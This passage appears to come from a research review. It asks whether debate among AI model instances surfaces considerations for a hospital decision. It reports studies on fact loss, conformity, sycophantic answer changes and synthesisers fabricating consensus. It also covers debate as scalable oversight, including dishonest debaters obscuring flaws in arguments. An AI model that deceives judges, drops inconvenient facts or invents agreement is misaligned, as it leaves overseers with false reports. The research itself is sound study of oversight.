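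| Model | Caught: one instance | Caught: team | Caught: any of three runs | False alarms: one instance | False alarms: team | False alarms: any of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 61.3 | 73.3 | 85.4 | 16.0 | 25.4 | 35.1 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 79.2 | 83.4 | 95.6 | 4.7 | 7.6 | 17.4 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 82.5 | 87.7 | 92.9 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 99.4 | 99.1 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.1 |

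Three runs of one instance caught more defects than the team on every model, using the same number of calls but more tokens. On the two Claude models, the three runs also had a better balance between defects caught and false alarms. On the two Qwen models, they also raised many more false alarms. The three runs on Qwen used a setting that makes answers more varied, so that comparison is less controlled.

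The right balance depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Liu calculated the total harm from errors, assuming that one check in 50 involved a real defect and that a miss was between one and 200 times as bad as a false alarm. The team did not have the lowest total at any ratio. Reporting a defect only if at least two of three runs had found it worked best at low ratios, and reporting anything that any run had found worked best at high ratios. A hospital board loses a few minutes when it reads an irrelevant consideration but may harm patients if it misses an important one, so it should probably keep everything that any instance raises.

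A lack of context caused some of the team's problems. One instance often flagged a sentence that added a housing allowance to the applicant's income, because it had not been told that the sentence belonged to another instance's requirement. When Liu showed each instance the requirements the others were checking, both Claude models raised fewer false alarms. A hospital that uses a panel of roles should likewise tell each instance what the others are covering.

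These results do not settle the hospital's question, because the test covered only contradictions that a program could verify, not omissions or matters of judgment. Repeated runs did well because one run could catch what another had missed. The smallest model's three runs, for instance, disagreed on 39% of the individual checks. Three runs would do no better than one if none of them had any chance of noticing a missing night doctor.

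### When each debater knows something different

Instances with different information have a clear reason to talk, because each can raise points that the others could not. Hidden-profile tasks, which a group can solve only by pooling its members' facts, test whether instances raise these points.

Li, Naito and Shirado built 65 such tasks for groups of model instances in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026). In one task, four instances choose between three places of safety. All four know that a bridge leads to a city with well-supplied hotels. Only one knows that the river's water level is just below the bridge, and only one other knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Only the two facts together rule out the bridge.

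The instances discussed each task and then chose an answer. Across 15 models, the groups were right 30.1% of the time, while a single instance that had all the facts was right 80.7% of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1% in groups and 98.1% alone with all the facts. On three of the tasks, human groups were also less accurate after discussion (38.5%) than people who had all the facts from the start (60.4%).

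The groups failed because the instances did not share what they knew. Li and colleagues showed this on 18 of the tasks by making each instance's first message include every fact it held. Accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the instances could combine the facts once they had them. Asking the GPT-4.1 instances to share everything worked less well. In a test on three tasks, groups given that instruction reached 46.7%, compared with 73.3% for a single instance with all the facts.

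Dissent had mixed effects. Li and colleagues told some members of a group of four to take an adversarial stance, so this is one of the few tests here in which instances truly argued. One dissenter raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2%, probably by interrupting an early agreement on the wrong answer, but two dissenters raised it only to 34.2%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, one dissenter cut accuracy from 88.9% to 30.6%, apparently by disrupting groups that had already been sharing their facts well.

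A milder form of opposition raised accuracy on all three models that the researchers tried. For two rounds, each instance had to share one or two relevant facts and give one reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each then summarised the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting. Accuracy on the 18 tasks rose from 3.7% to 80.0% with GPT-4.1, from 17.3% to 72.7% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 4.3% to 74.3% with a smaller Gemini model. It is unclear how much the objections contributed, because the procedure also required fact-sharing, and making the instances disclose everything without raising objections raised accuracy even more.

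These models date from 2025, and newer ones may share facts more readily. Still, the results suggest a risk in giving one of the hospital's debaters the night rota and the other the system's test results. If the debaters only mention what helps their side, the synthesiser may never see that the rota lists no doctor after midnight. Copying both documents into the first exchange would avoid this. But if both are short enough for one instance to read, the hospital could give them to a single instance, and no fact would depend on a debater sharing it.

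Hidden profiles also test only part of what the hospital needs. In these tasks, every relevant fact is already in some instance's instructions, and the group only has to share it. The consideration the hospital is missing may not be in any instance's document, so an instance would have to think of it, and sharing information can't ensure that one will.

### Counting considerations directly

To answer this question, a study would need to count the distinct considerations raised on open-ended decisions by debaters with opposing sides, by a single pass, and by a single pass told to list the strongest objections to its own advice. None of these studies makes that comparison. The peer-review panels had no assigned sides, the credit-memo team's members did not communicate with each other, and the hidden-profile tests scored answers instead of considerations.

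Prakash's experiment comes closest to answering this question, because it counted the assumptions and risks that each method wrote down. The counts give little support to debate. A careful single instance stated far more assumptions than free debate did and named more risks than the staged system. The counts do not show whether some items repeated the same point in different words.

Han and Martelaro's design experiment suggests the opposite, since the adversarial model raised some concerns that no student had thought of. But they compared the model with students, and asking the model for its concerns in a single pass might have produced the same ones.

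Two further results suggest that debate can even reduce the number of considerations found. Liu notes that when Chen and colleagues tested two earlier debate methods on finding errors, the methods mostly made the reports more precise but caught fewer errors. A system that D'Arcy and colleagues built in 2024 to review scientific papers had a similar weakness. When its team of instances worked from the same task prompt as a single instance, the team's reviews matched fewer of the human reviewers' comments than the single instance's did, although a slightly larger share of the team's comments matched a human one.

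This kind of filter is useful to someone who wants a short, reliable report, but the hospital wants to see the considerations before anyone discards them. An instance may also have raised a point that the group then dropped, which needs a different remedy from a point that nobody thought of. Distinguishing the two requires counting the considerations at every step, from the openings to the synthesis.

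## What gets lost or distorted as models discuss and summarise?

A consideration raised in an instance's opening can be lost or distorted before it reaches the synthesis. The debaters may stop mentioning it as they answer one another, or the synthesiser may leave it out or change its meaning. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the discussion by following individual facts from round to round.

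The study used 710 personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum and 1,044 news stories, each with a yes-or-no question. In one dilemma, the writer has paid for a holiday abroad with a boyfriend whose passport expired in May 2018. The writer has reminded him several times to renew it, and now plans to say nothing more and travel alone if he misses the deadline. The question is whether the writer is wrong.

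GPT-5 split each text into *atomic facts*, short statements with one checkable claim each, and merged those that overlapped. It marked a fact as critical if leaving it out could change how people interpret the issue, which tradeoffs they consider or what they decide. The dilemmas averaged 7.6 critical facts out of 11.8, and the news stories 8.2 out of 15.8. GPT-5 then sorted the facts into four partial views that together contained all of them. Each instance received one view and an assigned answer, yes or no.

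Each instance first wrote a post that had to mention all its facts. Then, in each of three rounds, it read other instances' posts and updated its own. It was told to keep its facts and details as far as possible, but to write "one coherent paragraph" rather than a list. The later prompts also included its previous post but not its original facts, so a fact dropped from a post could return only if another instance mentioned it.

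### How many facts survive

After each round, GPT-5 checked which facts each post still contained. The table shows the percentage of critical facts that at least one instance still mentioned, in groups where every instance read all the others' posts.

| Model and material | First posts | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, dilemmas | 100 | 79.0 | 60.1 | 46.5 |
| GPT-4.1, news | 100 | 65.9 | 43.5 | 32.2 |
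| Gemini 3, dilemmas | 100 | 92.9 | 84.7 | 76.7 |
| Gemini 3, news | 99.9 | 84.9 | 72.7 | 64.8 |
| Qwen 3.5, dilemmas | 100 | 95.2 | 85.2 | 78.3 |
| Qwen 3.5, news | 99.8 | 92.4 | 80.0 | 71.5 |

Losses were worst when each instance read only its neighbours in a chain or tree. In these setups, GPT-4.1 lost about 72% of the critical facts in the news stories.

Reading other posts caused most of this loss, which Wan and colleagues call *factual attrition*. When instances of GPT-4.1 rewrote their own posts three times without seeing other posts, they lost 19.2% of the critical facts in the news stories, compared with 67.8% in the full discussion. The differences between models may partly reflect how briefly each one writes. When asked to describe news articles, GPT-4.1 wrote 87 words on average, Qwen 3.5 wrote 133 and Gemini 3 wrote 146.

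Wan and colleagues also scored each instance on how well it kept its own facts. They divided the number of facts that appear in both its original view and its latest post by the number that appear in either. This score fell as low as 0.12, but it exaggerates the loss because it also falls when an instance adds facts from other posts. An instance that keeps its five original facts and adds five others scores 5 ÷ 10, or 0.5, although it has lost nothing. The percentages in the table do not have this problem.

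The facts that survived tended to be the more general ones. In the passport dilemma, one instance's first post mentioned the expiry date and how long the couple had been together, but its last post omitted both and referred only to "numerous reminders". In the hospital's debate, "there are concerns about staffing at night" might survive while "the rota lists no doctor after midnight" disappears, although only the second gives the board something to check.

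GPT-5 judged that the facts left after three rounds would seriously mislead a reader in 64.5% of the dilemmas and 58.4% of the news stories. Wan and colleagues also tested groups on easier dilemmas, on which people agreed and a single instance with all the facts gave the right answer, and the groups got 19.2% of them wrong. This is weaker evidence that lost facts lead to bad decisions, because the researchers had picked cases where the groups could not do better than the single instance, and because the groups' members started with only some of the facts.

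These results depend on which facts GPT-5 chose as critical, so three people checked its choices. Shown two facts at a time, they picked the same one as GPT-5 in 76.7% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. They agreed with one another less on this question (0.541) than on which answer a post supported (0.947). People evidently disagree about which facts are critical, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The overall pattern still holds, because the losses were even larger when Wan and colleagues counted every fact.

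Telling instances to be stubborn kept more of them on different sides but barely affected how many facts survived. Groups that mixed GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept 59.8% of the critical facts in the news stories, compared with 35.7% for groups that mixed three GPT models. But groups of only Gemini 3 or only Qwen 3.5 kept more than either mixture, so mixing models may not itself have helped.

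The hospital's schedule has two protections that these discussions lacked. The debaters reread the hospital's brief at every step, and the synthesiser reads the openings and all later messages, so a fact remains available to it even if the debaters stop mentioning it. A synthesiser that receives only the final messages gets neither the facts dropped earlier nor any sign that they are missing.

### Do the debaters change their positions?

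The instances in these discussions also moved towards the same answer, which Wan and colleagues call *stance homogenization*. They measured it with *stance entropy*,

−Σ *p* log *p*,

where *p* is the share of instances on each side. With logarithms to base 2, an even split scores 1, a three-to-one split 0.81 and a unanimous group 0. GPT-4.1's score fell steadily over the three rounds.

Qian found almost the opposite on 50 survey questions about political and social issues, such as whether a university education matters more for a boy than for a girl. Two or three instances answered separately and then debated. Before each turn, Qian told the instance to seek common ground (friendly) or to stress-test the other's position (hostile), or gave it no special instruction (neutral). Qian then took five measurements.

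| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Agreement that a debater reports with the message it answers | "Strongly agree" in 70.7–96.3% of friendly replies and 9.5–19.3% of hostile ones |
| Agreement that an outside model sees in the reply's text | Same label as the debater's own in 81.8–92.2% of replies |
| Change of answer after a turn (debates between two) | 4.1–5.2% of turns |
| Strength of the position (two open models) | Probability of the current answer stayed above 90% on average; one model endorsed its earlier reasoning slightly less after an objection |
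| Final answer compared with the first | Unchanged in 92.2–96.6% of cases |

Tone therefore changed what the debaters wrote far more than their answers. In another test, Qian privately told one debater to oppose the other's main conclusion. The other debater then reported leaning towards disagreement in 76.0% of its replies, up from 25.7%. But it changed its answer in only 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% in the ordinary debates.

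The two studies' results may differ because Wan and colleagues assigned each instance an answer, while Qian let instances start from their own. A model seems to drift from an assigned answer towards the one it would have given anyway. In Wan and colleagues' discussions, the final majority matched the model's direct answer in 59% to 76% of cases. Qian's debaters had little room to shift in this way, and under neutral instructions they strongly agreed with most of each other's messages.

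The studies also measured different things. A group can become unanimous even when very few of its members change their answers. If seven instances split six to one, one change makes them unanimous. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, an experiment with seven models, Shu (2026) found that only 11.8% of individual verdicts changed in the first round of debate, yet the share of unanimous panels rose from 39.5% to 95.2%.

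Whether the debaters have different information may also matter. The instances in *The Deliberative Illusion* held different facts, so they had a reason to revise their views after reading one another. Qian's debaters all worked from the same question, and Qian recommends giving debaters different information or tools instead of relying on different models. Neither study varied these conditions one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

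For the hospital, this makes a change of position hard to interpret. If the model is inclined to recommend a trial, an instance told to argue for switching on now may concede point after point because it is returning to that inclination, not because the case for switching on is weak. The synthesiser can check for this by looking at the openings.

### Why instances abandon a right answer

Models sometimes change their answers for reasons unrelated to the other debaters. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five instances of GPT-4o answer 4,900 multiple-choice questions, then studied the 1,040 on which the instances disagreed. Instances that reconsidered their answers alone changed them 37% of the time. For other models, the rate ranged from 12% to 74%. A study that counts every change during a debate as influence will therefore overstate the debate's effect.

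*Conformity* means adopting an answer because most others hold it. Shu's experiment is a good test because it separates the influence of the majority itself from that of its arguments. Seven models from seven companies judged whether computer programs were correct, then judged again after seeing different kinds of information about the other six models' verdicts. The table covers 280 programs that the panel judged under every condition.

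| What each model saw before judging again | Unanimous panels afterwards |
|---|---|
| No second judgment | 43.2% |
| Nothing new, only a request to look again | 83.6% |
| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 78.2% |
| The others' real verdicts without reasons | 89.6% |
| The others' real verdicts and reasons | 93.9% |

Letting the models reconsider was enough to produce most of the agreement. Their changes also showed conformity, since 89.5% went towards the displayed majority even when the displayed verdicts were random. Showing the real reasons along with the verdicts raised unanimity by only 4.3 percentage points over showing the verdicts alone.

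Debate raised the panels' accuracy only from 91.8% to 92.4%, but it made their mistakes much harder to spot. Before the debate, at least one model dissented in 16 of the panels' 24 wrong decisions. After three rounds, the panels made 22 wrong decisions, all unanimous. One model correctly found a bug, then dropped its objection because "the majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation".

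Shu's figures mostly describe easier programs, because more than half of the original 600 were excluded and disputed ones were excluded most often. A program was excluded when any model, usually the same one, gave an answer that the scoring software could not read.

*Sycophancy* is excessive agreement for the sake of harmony, and it can happen even between two debaters, where there is no majority to follow. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) wrote eight sets of instructions, ranging from a "troublemaker", who reasons independently and is willing to disagree, to a "peacemaker", who puts agreement before accuracy. They tested every combination in debates between two instances.

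When both debaters were copies of Qwen3 32B, accuracy on common-sense questions ranged from 82.0%, with two peacemakers, to 83.9%. The gap between the best and worst combinations was largest, at 5.9 percentage points, when Qwen debated Llama on harder knowledge questions. The best combinations often paired a more agreeable debater with a less agreeable one. Sycophancy therefore harms accuracy, but changing the debaters' instructions had only a modest effect.

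Yao and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.902 between how sycophantic a debater was and how often it gave up a right answer. That figure probably overstates the link, because the model that scored sycophancy checked for answers changed without independent reasoning. A debater that gives up a right answer to match its opponent is therefore likely to score high on both measures.

A debater can also change its answer because a bad argument convinces it. Hao and colleagues isolated such cases by asking each debater to answer again in three separate conditions: alone, after seeing the others' answers, and after seeing their answers and reasoning. In 487 cases, a debater kept its answer in the first two conditions and adopted another's only when it saw the reasoning. The reasoning misled debaters about as often as it corrected them, with 166 changes from right to wrong, 146 from wrong to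 right, and 175 from one wrong answer to another.

This is partly because many instances had no right answer to adopt. Among those that were wrong and stayed wrong on their own, 49.2% had no peer with the right answer. Exchange favoured the right answer only when an instance in the group already had it. When Hao and colleagues compared instances with similar support from their peers, wrong instances with access to a right answer adopted it 40.4% of the time after reading the others' reasoning, while right instances switched to a wrong answer 32.1% of the time.

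Including a weaker model raises the risk that debate will lower accuracy. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) compared models' votes before and after two rounds of debate. In a group with two copies of Llama 3.1 8B and one of the weaker Mistral 7B, accuracy on general-knowledge exams fell from 51.8% to 43.6%. In a group with one GPT-4o-mini and two Llamas, it rose from 65.0% to 68.0%.

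False evidence can spread in the same way. Wan and colleagues gave one instance a fabricated version of a news story and gave the others true but incomplete facts. The fabrication appeared in 58.9% of the groups' final outputs, although GPT-4.1 recognised every fabrication when it could read the full article. If one of the hospital's debaters invents an accuracy figure for the X-ray system, the other needs the supplier's test results to refute it.

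### What the synthesiser leaves out or makes up

Even with a complete record of the debate, a synthesiser may misrepresent it, for example by dropping a point because only one debater made it. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) gives an idea of how often a lone debater is right on questions with known answers. Across six benchmarks, 39.1% of the debates ended with two debaters against one, and the lone debater was right in 25.5% of those splits. A majority vote therefore discarded a right answer in about one debate in ten.

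A language model that read the whole debate and decided when to overrule the majority, to recover correct minority answers, lowered accuracy by 1.37 percentage points. Shu notes that only 42.7% of its interventions were correct. A small classifier trained on features of the debates overruled 48 majorities, 39 of them correctly, and raised accuracy by 1.71 points. But training such a classifier requires questions with known answers, which the hospital does not have. Its synthesiser would do better to report a minority point with its reasons than to discard it on a guess that it is wrong.

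The synthesiser may also invent a compromise. If one debater argues for switching on now and the other for a trial, the synthesiser might write that "both sides support a phased introduction", although neither suggested it. A new option can be useful, but the board needs to know that it came from the synthesiser and that nobody has argued against it yet.

Masłowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Fabricated Consensus*, looked for such compromises in 90 simulated debates by a crisis committee with a fixed budget. A stronger model compared each sentence of the synthesis with the record of the debate, and the researchers calculated

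support = sentences that the record supports ÷ all sentences.

The average was only 0.288 when the debaters were in severe conflict and 0.183 when the conflict was mild, so most sentences failed the check. Masłowski and Chudziak attribute this to the pressure to reconcile incompatible positions, but support was lower in the mild conflicts, so conflict cannot be the whole explanation. Some of the unsupported sentences may have been harmless, such as a recommendation that followed from the debate but did not appear in it.

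The synthesiser's instructions also pushed it towards consensus and gave it no way to report that there was none. The experiment therefore shows that a synthesiser can invent agreement under these instructions, but not how often an ordinary one does. No human checked the stronger model's judgments either.

A synthesis can also create *false balance*, the opposite of dropping a minority point, by presenting a weak objection as if it were as serious as a strong one. This may happen because each debater put equal effort into its case. None of these experiments measured false balance, but Qian's hostile instructions produced plenty of stated disagreement and few changed answers, which suggests that assigning sides could make a dispute look more serious than it is.

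### Remedies for each kind of loss

No single remedy covers all these failures, since some happen before the synthesiser starts and others happen while it writes.

| Failure | Remedy | How the hospital could apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Differences disappear as instances reconsider or follow the majority | Independent openings | Save the first version of each opening before any instance revises it or reads another's |
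| Facts drop out of later messages | Shared ledger | Keep a numbered list of points that debaters can add to or dispute but not delete from |
| Repeated messages crowd out a rare one | Selective message retention | Pass on the original text of the messages that differ most |
| The synthesis hides a dispute | Minority report | Let the synthesiser report that there is no agreement, and quote the message behind each remaining objection |

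The case for *independent openings* is the strongest, because Shu found that most disagreement disappears the first time models answer again, even when they see nothing new. Limiting the number of rounds would not prevent this. Shu also tried replacing one model's vote with the result of running some of the software tests. This corrected the panel's verdict on two of 291 programs before the debate, but changed none after one round, because the majorities had become too large for one vote to matter. The hospital should likewise compare the openings with its own records before the rebuttals begin, while the differences between the instances still show where to look.

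A *shared ledger* helps prevent facts from being lost. After the opening statements, one model instance numbers every distinct point and lists it with the sentence it came from. The debaters cite points by number and may add, qualify or dispute them. The synthesiser must then state whether each point supports an option, was refuted by another fact, or did not matter. The full record of the debate contains the same points, but a numbered list makes it easier to notice if the synthesiser skips one.

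Wan and colleagues suggest such a ledger but did not test one. The first posts in their study provide indirect support, since they included nearly every fact when the instructions required the instances to mention them all. The main risk is that the instance compiling the ledger changes a point's meaning when rewording it, so each entry should include the original sentence.

*Selective message retention* becomes useful when there are many instances. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Hear Both Sides*, explain why extra messages soon stop adding information. If *N* equally reliable messages have an average correlation of *ρ* with one another, they are worth only

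*N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

independent messages. Ten messages with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.8. In their method, a filtering instance reads all the messages and picks those that disagree most with one another and with the majority. It returns only the numbers of the messages it has chosen, and the system passes on the originals, so the filter cannot soften a disagreement by rewriting it.

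With four small models on six tests, this filter gave higher average accuracy than both ordinary debate and a majority vote. For Llama 3.1 8B, the averages were 71.1% with the filter, 68.9% with ordinary debate and 68.5% with a majority vote. Part of the gain may come from other changes, because the debaters also saw confidence scores and the result of the last vote. Nguyen and colleagues measured accuracy, not how many facts the debate preserved. The filter could even remove a fact that only one instance mentions, if that instance agrees with the majority. The hospital should therefore choose messages for the new considerations they contain, not for the option they favour. With only two debaters, it does not need a filter.

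Another way to protect disagreement is to add a model instance whose job is to dissent. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025) tried this on difficult medical questions in *Silence is Not Consensus*. Groups of model instances often settled on a diagnosis without real discussion, and two earlier systems did so on 61% to 89% of the questions. With a dissenter that challenged weak reasoning more forcefully as agreement grew, the figure fell to between 11% and 17%.

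That fall is unsurprising, because the dissenter's task was to break the silence. It is less clear that silence caused the wrong diagnoses. In one of the earlier systems, 64.0% of all answers to one set of questions came without discussion, as did 61.9% of the wrong ones. The hospital's debaters already take opposing sides, so a third instance that dissents on principle would probably add less than the dissenter did in those groups.

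A *minority report* preserves the disagreement that remains when the synthesiser starts writing. Masłowski and Chudziak's system produces one when the synthesis fails their check. The synthesiser gets up to three attempts to fix its unsupported sentences. These attempts raised average support to about 0.6, but the check requires 0.95. In 75% of the severe conflicts and 60% of the mild ones, the system replaced the synthesis with a list of the unresolved claims and the conflicting sources.

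When the model that wrote the synthesis also checked it, it approved unsupported compromises 85.6% of the time. So the hospital should have a different and preferably stronger model compare the synthesis with the debate.

People seem willing to accept a report that a debate ended without agreement. Masłowski and Chudziak showed 33 people, mostly students and graduates in technical subjects, the record of a deadlocked debate and two reports on it, one a smooth compromise and the other a plain statement of the conflict. The readers rated their trust in the plain statement at 3.27 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.45 for the compromise, and about three quarters found the plain statement more faithful to the evidence. But they could compare the reports with the debate, which a hospital board that receives only the synthesis could not do. Across the study, two thirds of the readers found the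 ordinary syntheses more fluent and diplomatic.

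## Does debate help a judge who cannot check the arguments alone?

Suppose one of the hospital's debaters says that the X-ray system sends one dangerous scan in 500 to the bottom of the queue, and the other says one in 50 (both figures are invented). Few board members could tell on their own which figure is right. Irving and colleagues designed debate for judges in this position.

### Why lying should be harder

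An honest debater can defeat a liar by showing that one part of the liar's story is false. Irving and colleagues use a debate about prime numbers to show how much this can help a weak judge. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below one billion. She must also state how many of them are in the lower half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob picks a half with a wrong count. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about 30 splits, they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

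"AI Safety via Debate" also reports a small experiment with pictures of handwritten digits, which the debaters could see and the judge, a simple image classifier, could not. One debater argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing single pixels until the judge had six. The judge identified 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels, and 88.9% from pixels the debaters chose when the liar had to name its false digit in advance. When any wrong answer counted as a win for the liar, accuracy fell to 74.4%.

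In both examples, the judge can trust what it sees at the last step, and the honest side knows where the lie is. In an ordinary argument, either condition can fail. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues ask whether telling the truth is still easier than lying when statements are hard to fact-check, and whether people can judge accurately when debaters are better than them at persuasion and deception. Irving and colleagues also worry about *belief bias*, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. They wanted debaters to choose which answer to argue for so that nobody has to lie, but many later experiments assign one debater the false answer.

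### When neither debater can find the flaw

In the prime-number debate, Bob can always work out which half of the count is wrong. But a dishonest debater can split an easy question into subclaims so difficult that the opponent cannot find the false one, even if both debaters know there is one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) calls this the *obfuscated arguments problem* and notes that it arose naturally in earlier experiments. For example, a debater might argue that the X-ray system is safe because it passed 300 technical tests. If one crucial test was faulty and nobody can tell which, the opponent cannot point to the flaw in the argument.

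Brown-Cohen and colleagues address this by changing who has to find the error. In *prover-estimator debate*, the prover breaks a claim into subclaims, and the estimator estimates the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability it thinks is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If neither side can find a flaw, the estimator wins. The estimator can therefore give many of the 300 tests low probabilities without knowing which one is faulty.

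They prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover with a comparable amount of computing. The cost is that some correct arguments lose. An honest prover can count on winning only with a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion survives small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims. (The first version of the proof defined stability wrongly, and a later version corrects the error.)

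*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why an argument's stability matters. Suppose a claim is true if most of the 99 papers on a topic support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so Alice must be wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Bob can check one of the 66 at random and have about a one-in-four chance of exposing her. But if Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single mistaken count could overturn it, and a random check might have just a one-in-50 chance of finding the mistake. In the paper's protocol, Bob can win by showing that Alice's argument is this fragile.

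Each paper may need its own argument, so Bob's chances shrink with every level. If every level resembles the first example, he has a (¼)³, or one in 64, chance of catching Alice three levels down. About 190 debates would then give him a 95% chance of catching her at least once, while checking everything would require going through 99³, or about 970,000, subclaims. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box that only answers questions.

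These guarantees apply to ideal debaters. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models to play a prover-estimator game about long texts with checkable answers. They call this the first complete trial of the protocol, and they report misaligned incentives even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

### When the judge cannot see the evidence

Most early experiments with language models made the judge weaker by hiding information. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes the usual design. The debaters have read a short story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the judge has not read. Each debater argues for one of two answers to a question about the story and can show the judge verified quotations. In the comparison condition, called *consultancy*, a single adviser argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time.

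In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found that debate beat the single adviser in this setting. People judging the debates reached up to 88% accuracy, and more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate. But debate's advantage weakens when the judge can also read the passage. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) take this as a sign that some of debate's benefit came from finding evidence for the judge rather than helping the judge check it.

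*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) extended the comparison to tasks such as mathematics, coding and logic. Debate again beat the single adviser, but on the reading questions it did not clearly beat a judge who answered alone without seeing the article. The researchers say the single adviser is probably a weak baseline because it argues for the wrong answer half the time.

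*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares asking one chatbot for advice to relying on a single adviser. It adds that many people in an earlier experiment misjudged because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. How much a debate would protect chatbot users depends on how often the adviser is wrong.

### Judges who already have an opinion

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics judged whether factual claims about the disease were true. Each person first gave an opinion and then questioned either two debating instances of GPT-4o or a single adviser over three rounds. The table shows the percentage of correct judgments.

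| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before single adviser | After single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 63.2 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 |
| Mainstream views | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 55.9 |
| Sceptical views | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |

Debate helped both people with mainstream views and sceptics by about seven percentage points. Its final lead over the single adviser was 15.2 points among people with mainstream views and 4.7 points among sceptics, though the lead among sceptics could be due to chance.

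The adviser's average hides a large difference. The session counts that Rahman and colleagues report imply that judges were right 84% of the time when the adviser argued for the truth and 37% of the time when it argued for a falsehood. Debate's 70% falls in between. If *q* is the share of questions on which the adviser is right, the single adviser does as well as debate when

0.84*q* + 0.37(1 − *q*) = 0.70,

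which gives a *q* of about 0.7. On these figures, an adviser who is right more than 70% of the time would serve people better than a debate in which one side always defends a falsehood. This is only a rough estimate, because people might trust a more reliable adviser more. Still, it suggests that debate is worth most to the hospital on questions where a single model is often wrong, such as how the X-ray system will perform on the hospital's own machines.

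In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate with a newer model and 507 people. Two instances of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known facts about science and technology, such as whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only funded early research. People judging alone first chose between two statements, then read a debate with three short turns per side and chose again.

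Debate raised the group's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy with a single adviser went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance. The debate group started below the 50% expected from random guessing, and it was still wrong 42.4% of the time after debate.

Models judging the same debates gave mixed results:

| Judge | Correct before debate (%) | Correct after debate (%) |
|---|---|---|
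| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 | 90.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma are too large to be chance. Most of these models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so debate had few errors to correct. But it made Gemma, a very small model, less accurate than a coin toss.

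Carro and colleagues also tested Irving and colleagues' suggestion of using several judges to reduce belief bias. When groups of people read a debate and voted, the majority was right 62.5% of the time, up from 43.1% before the debate. Discussing the debate afterwards did not help, as individual accuracy in the groups that did so was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Members of a hospital board could therefore write down their own views after reading the arguments and before discussing them.

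### When the judge can see everything

The hospital's synthesiser has the whole brief, so experiments that hide nothing from the judge are closer to its situation. Elasky and colleagues had a strong model solve coding and logic problems and a weaker model judge whether each solution was correct. Either the solver defended its answer alone, or a critic also examined it. The critic could agree with the solution, and the solver never had to defend a false answer it had been assigned, so the solver alone was a fairer baseline than the single adviser in earlier experiments.

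The table shows how much a critic improved the judge's score. The score is macro-F1, a measure out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.

| Solver and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | Qwen3.5 35B | Code | 14.0 |
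| gpt-oss 120B | gpt-oss 20B | Code | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | Qwen3 4B | Code | −0.2 |

The last two differences could be due to chance. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and once a critic had spoken, the judge checked solutions much less often and instead summarised the objection as testimony. There were only five pairs, and the two conditions held or failed together in each, so the experiment cannot show which matters more.

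Most of the benefit came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single critique produced nearly all of the improvement. Rebuttals had also added little in the experiment on software requirements.

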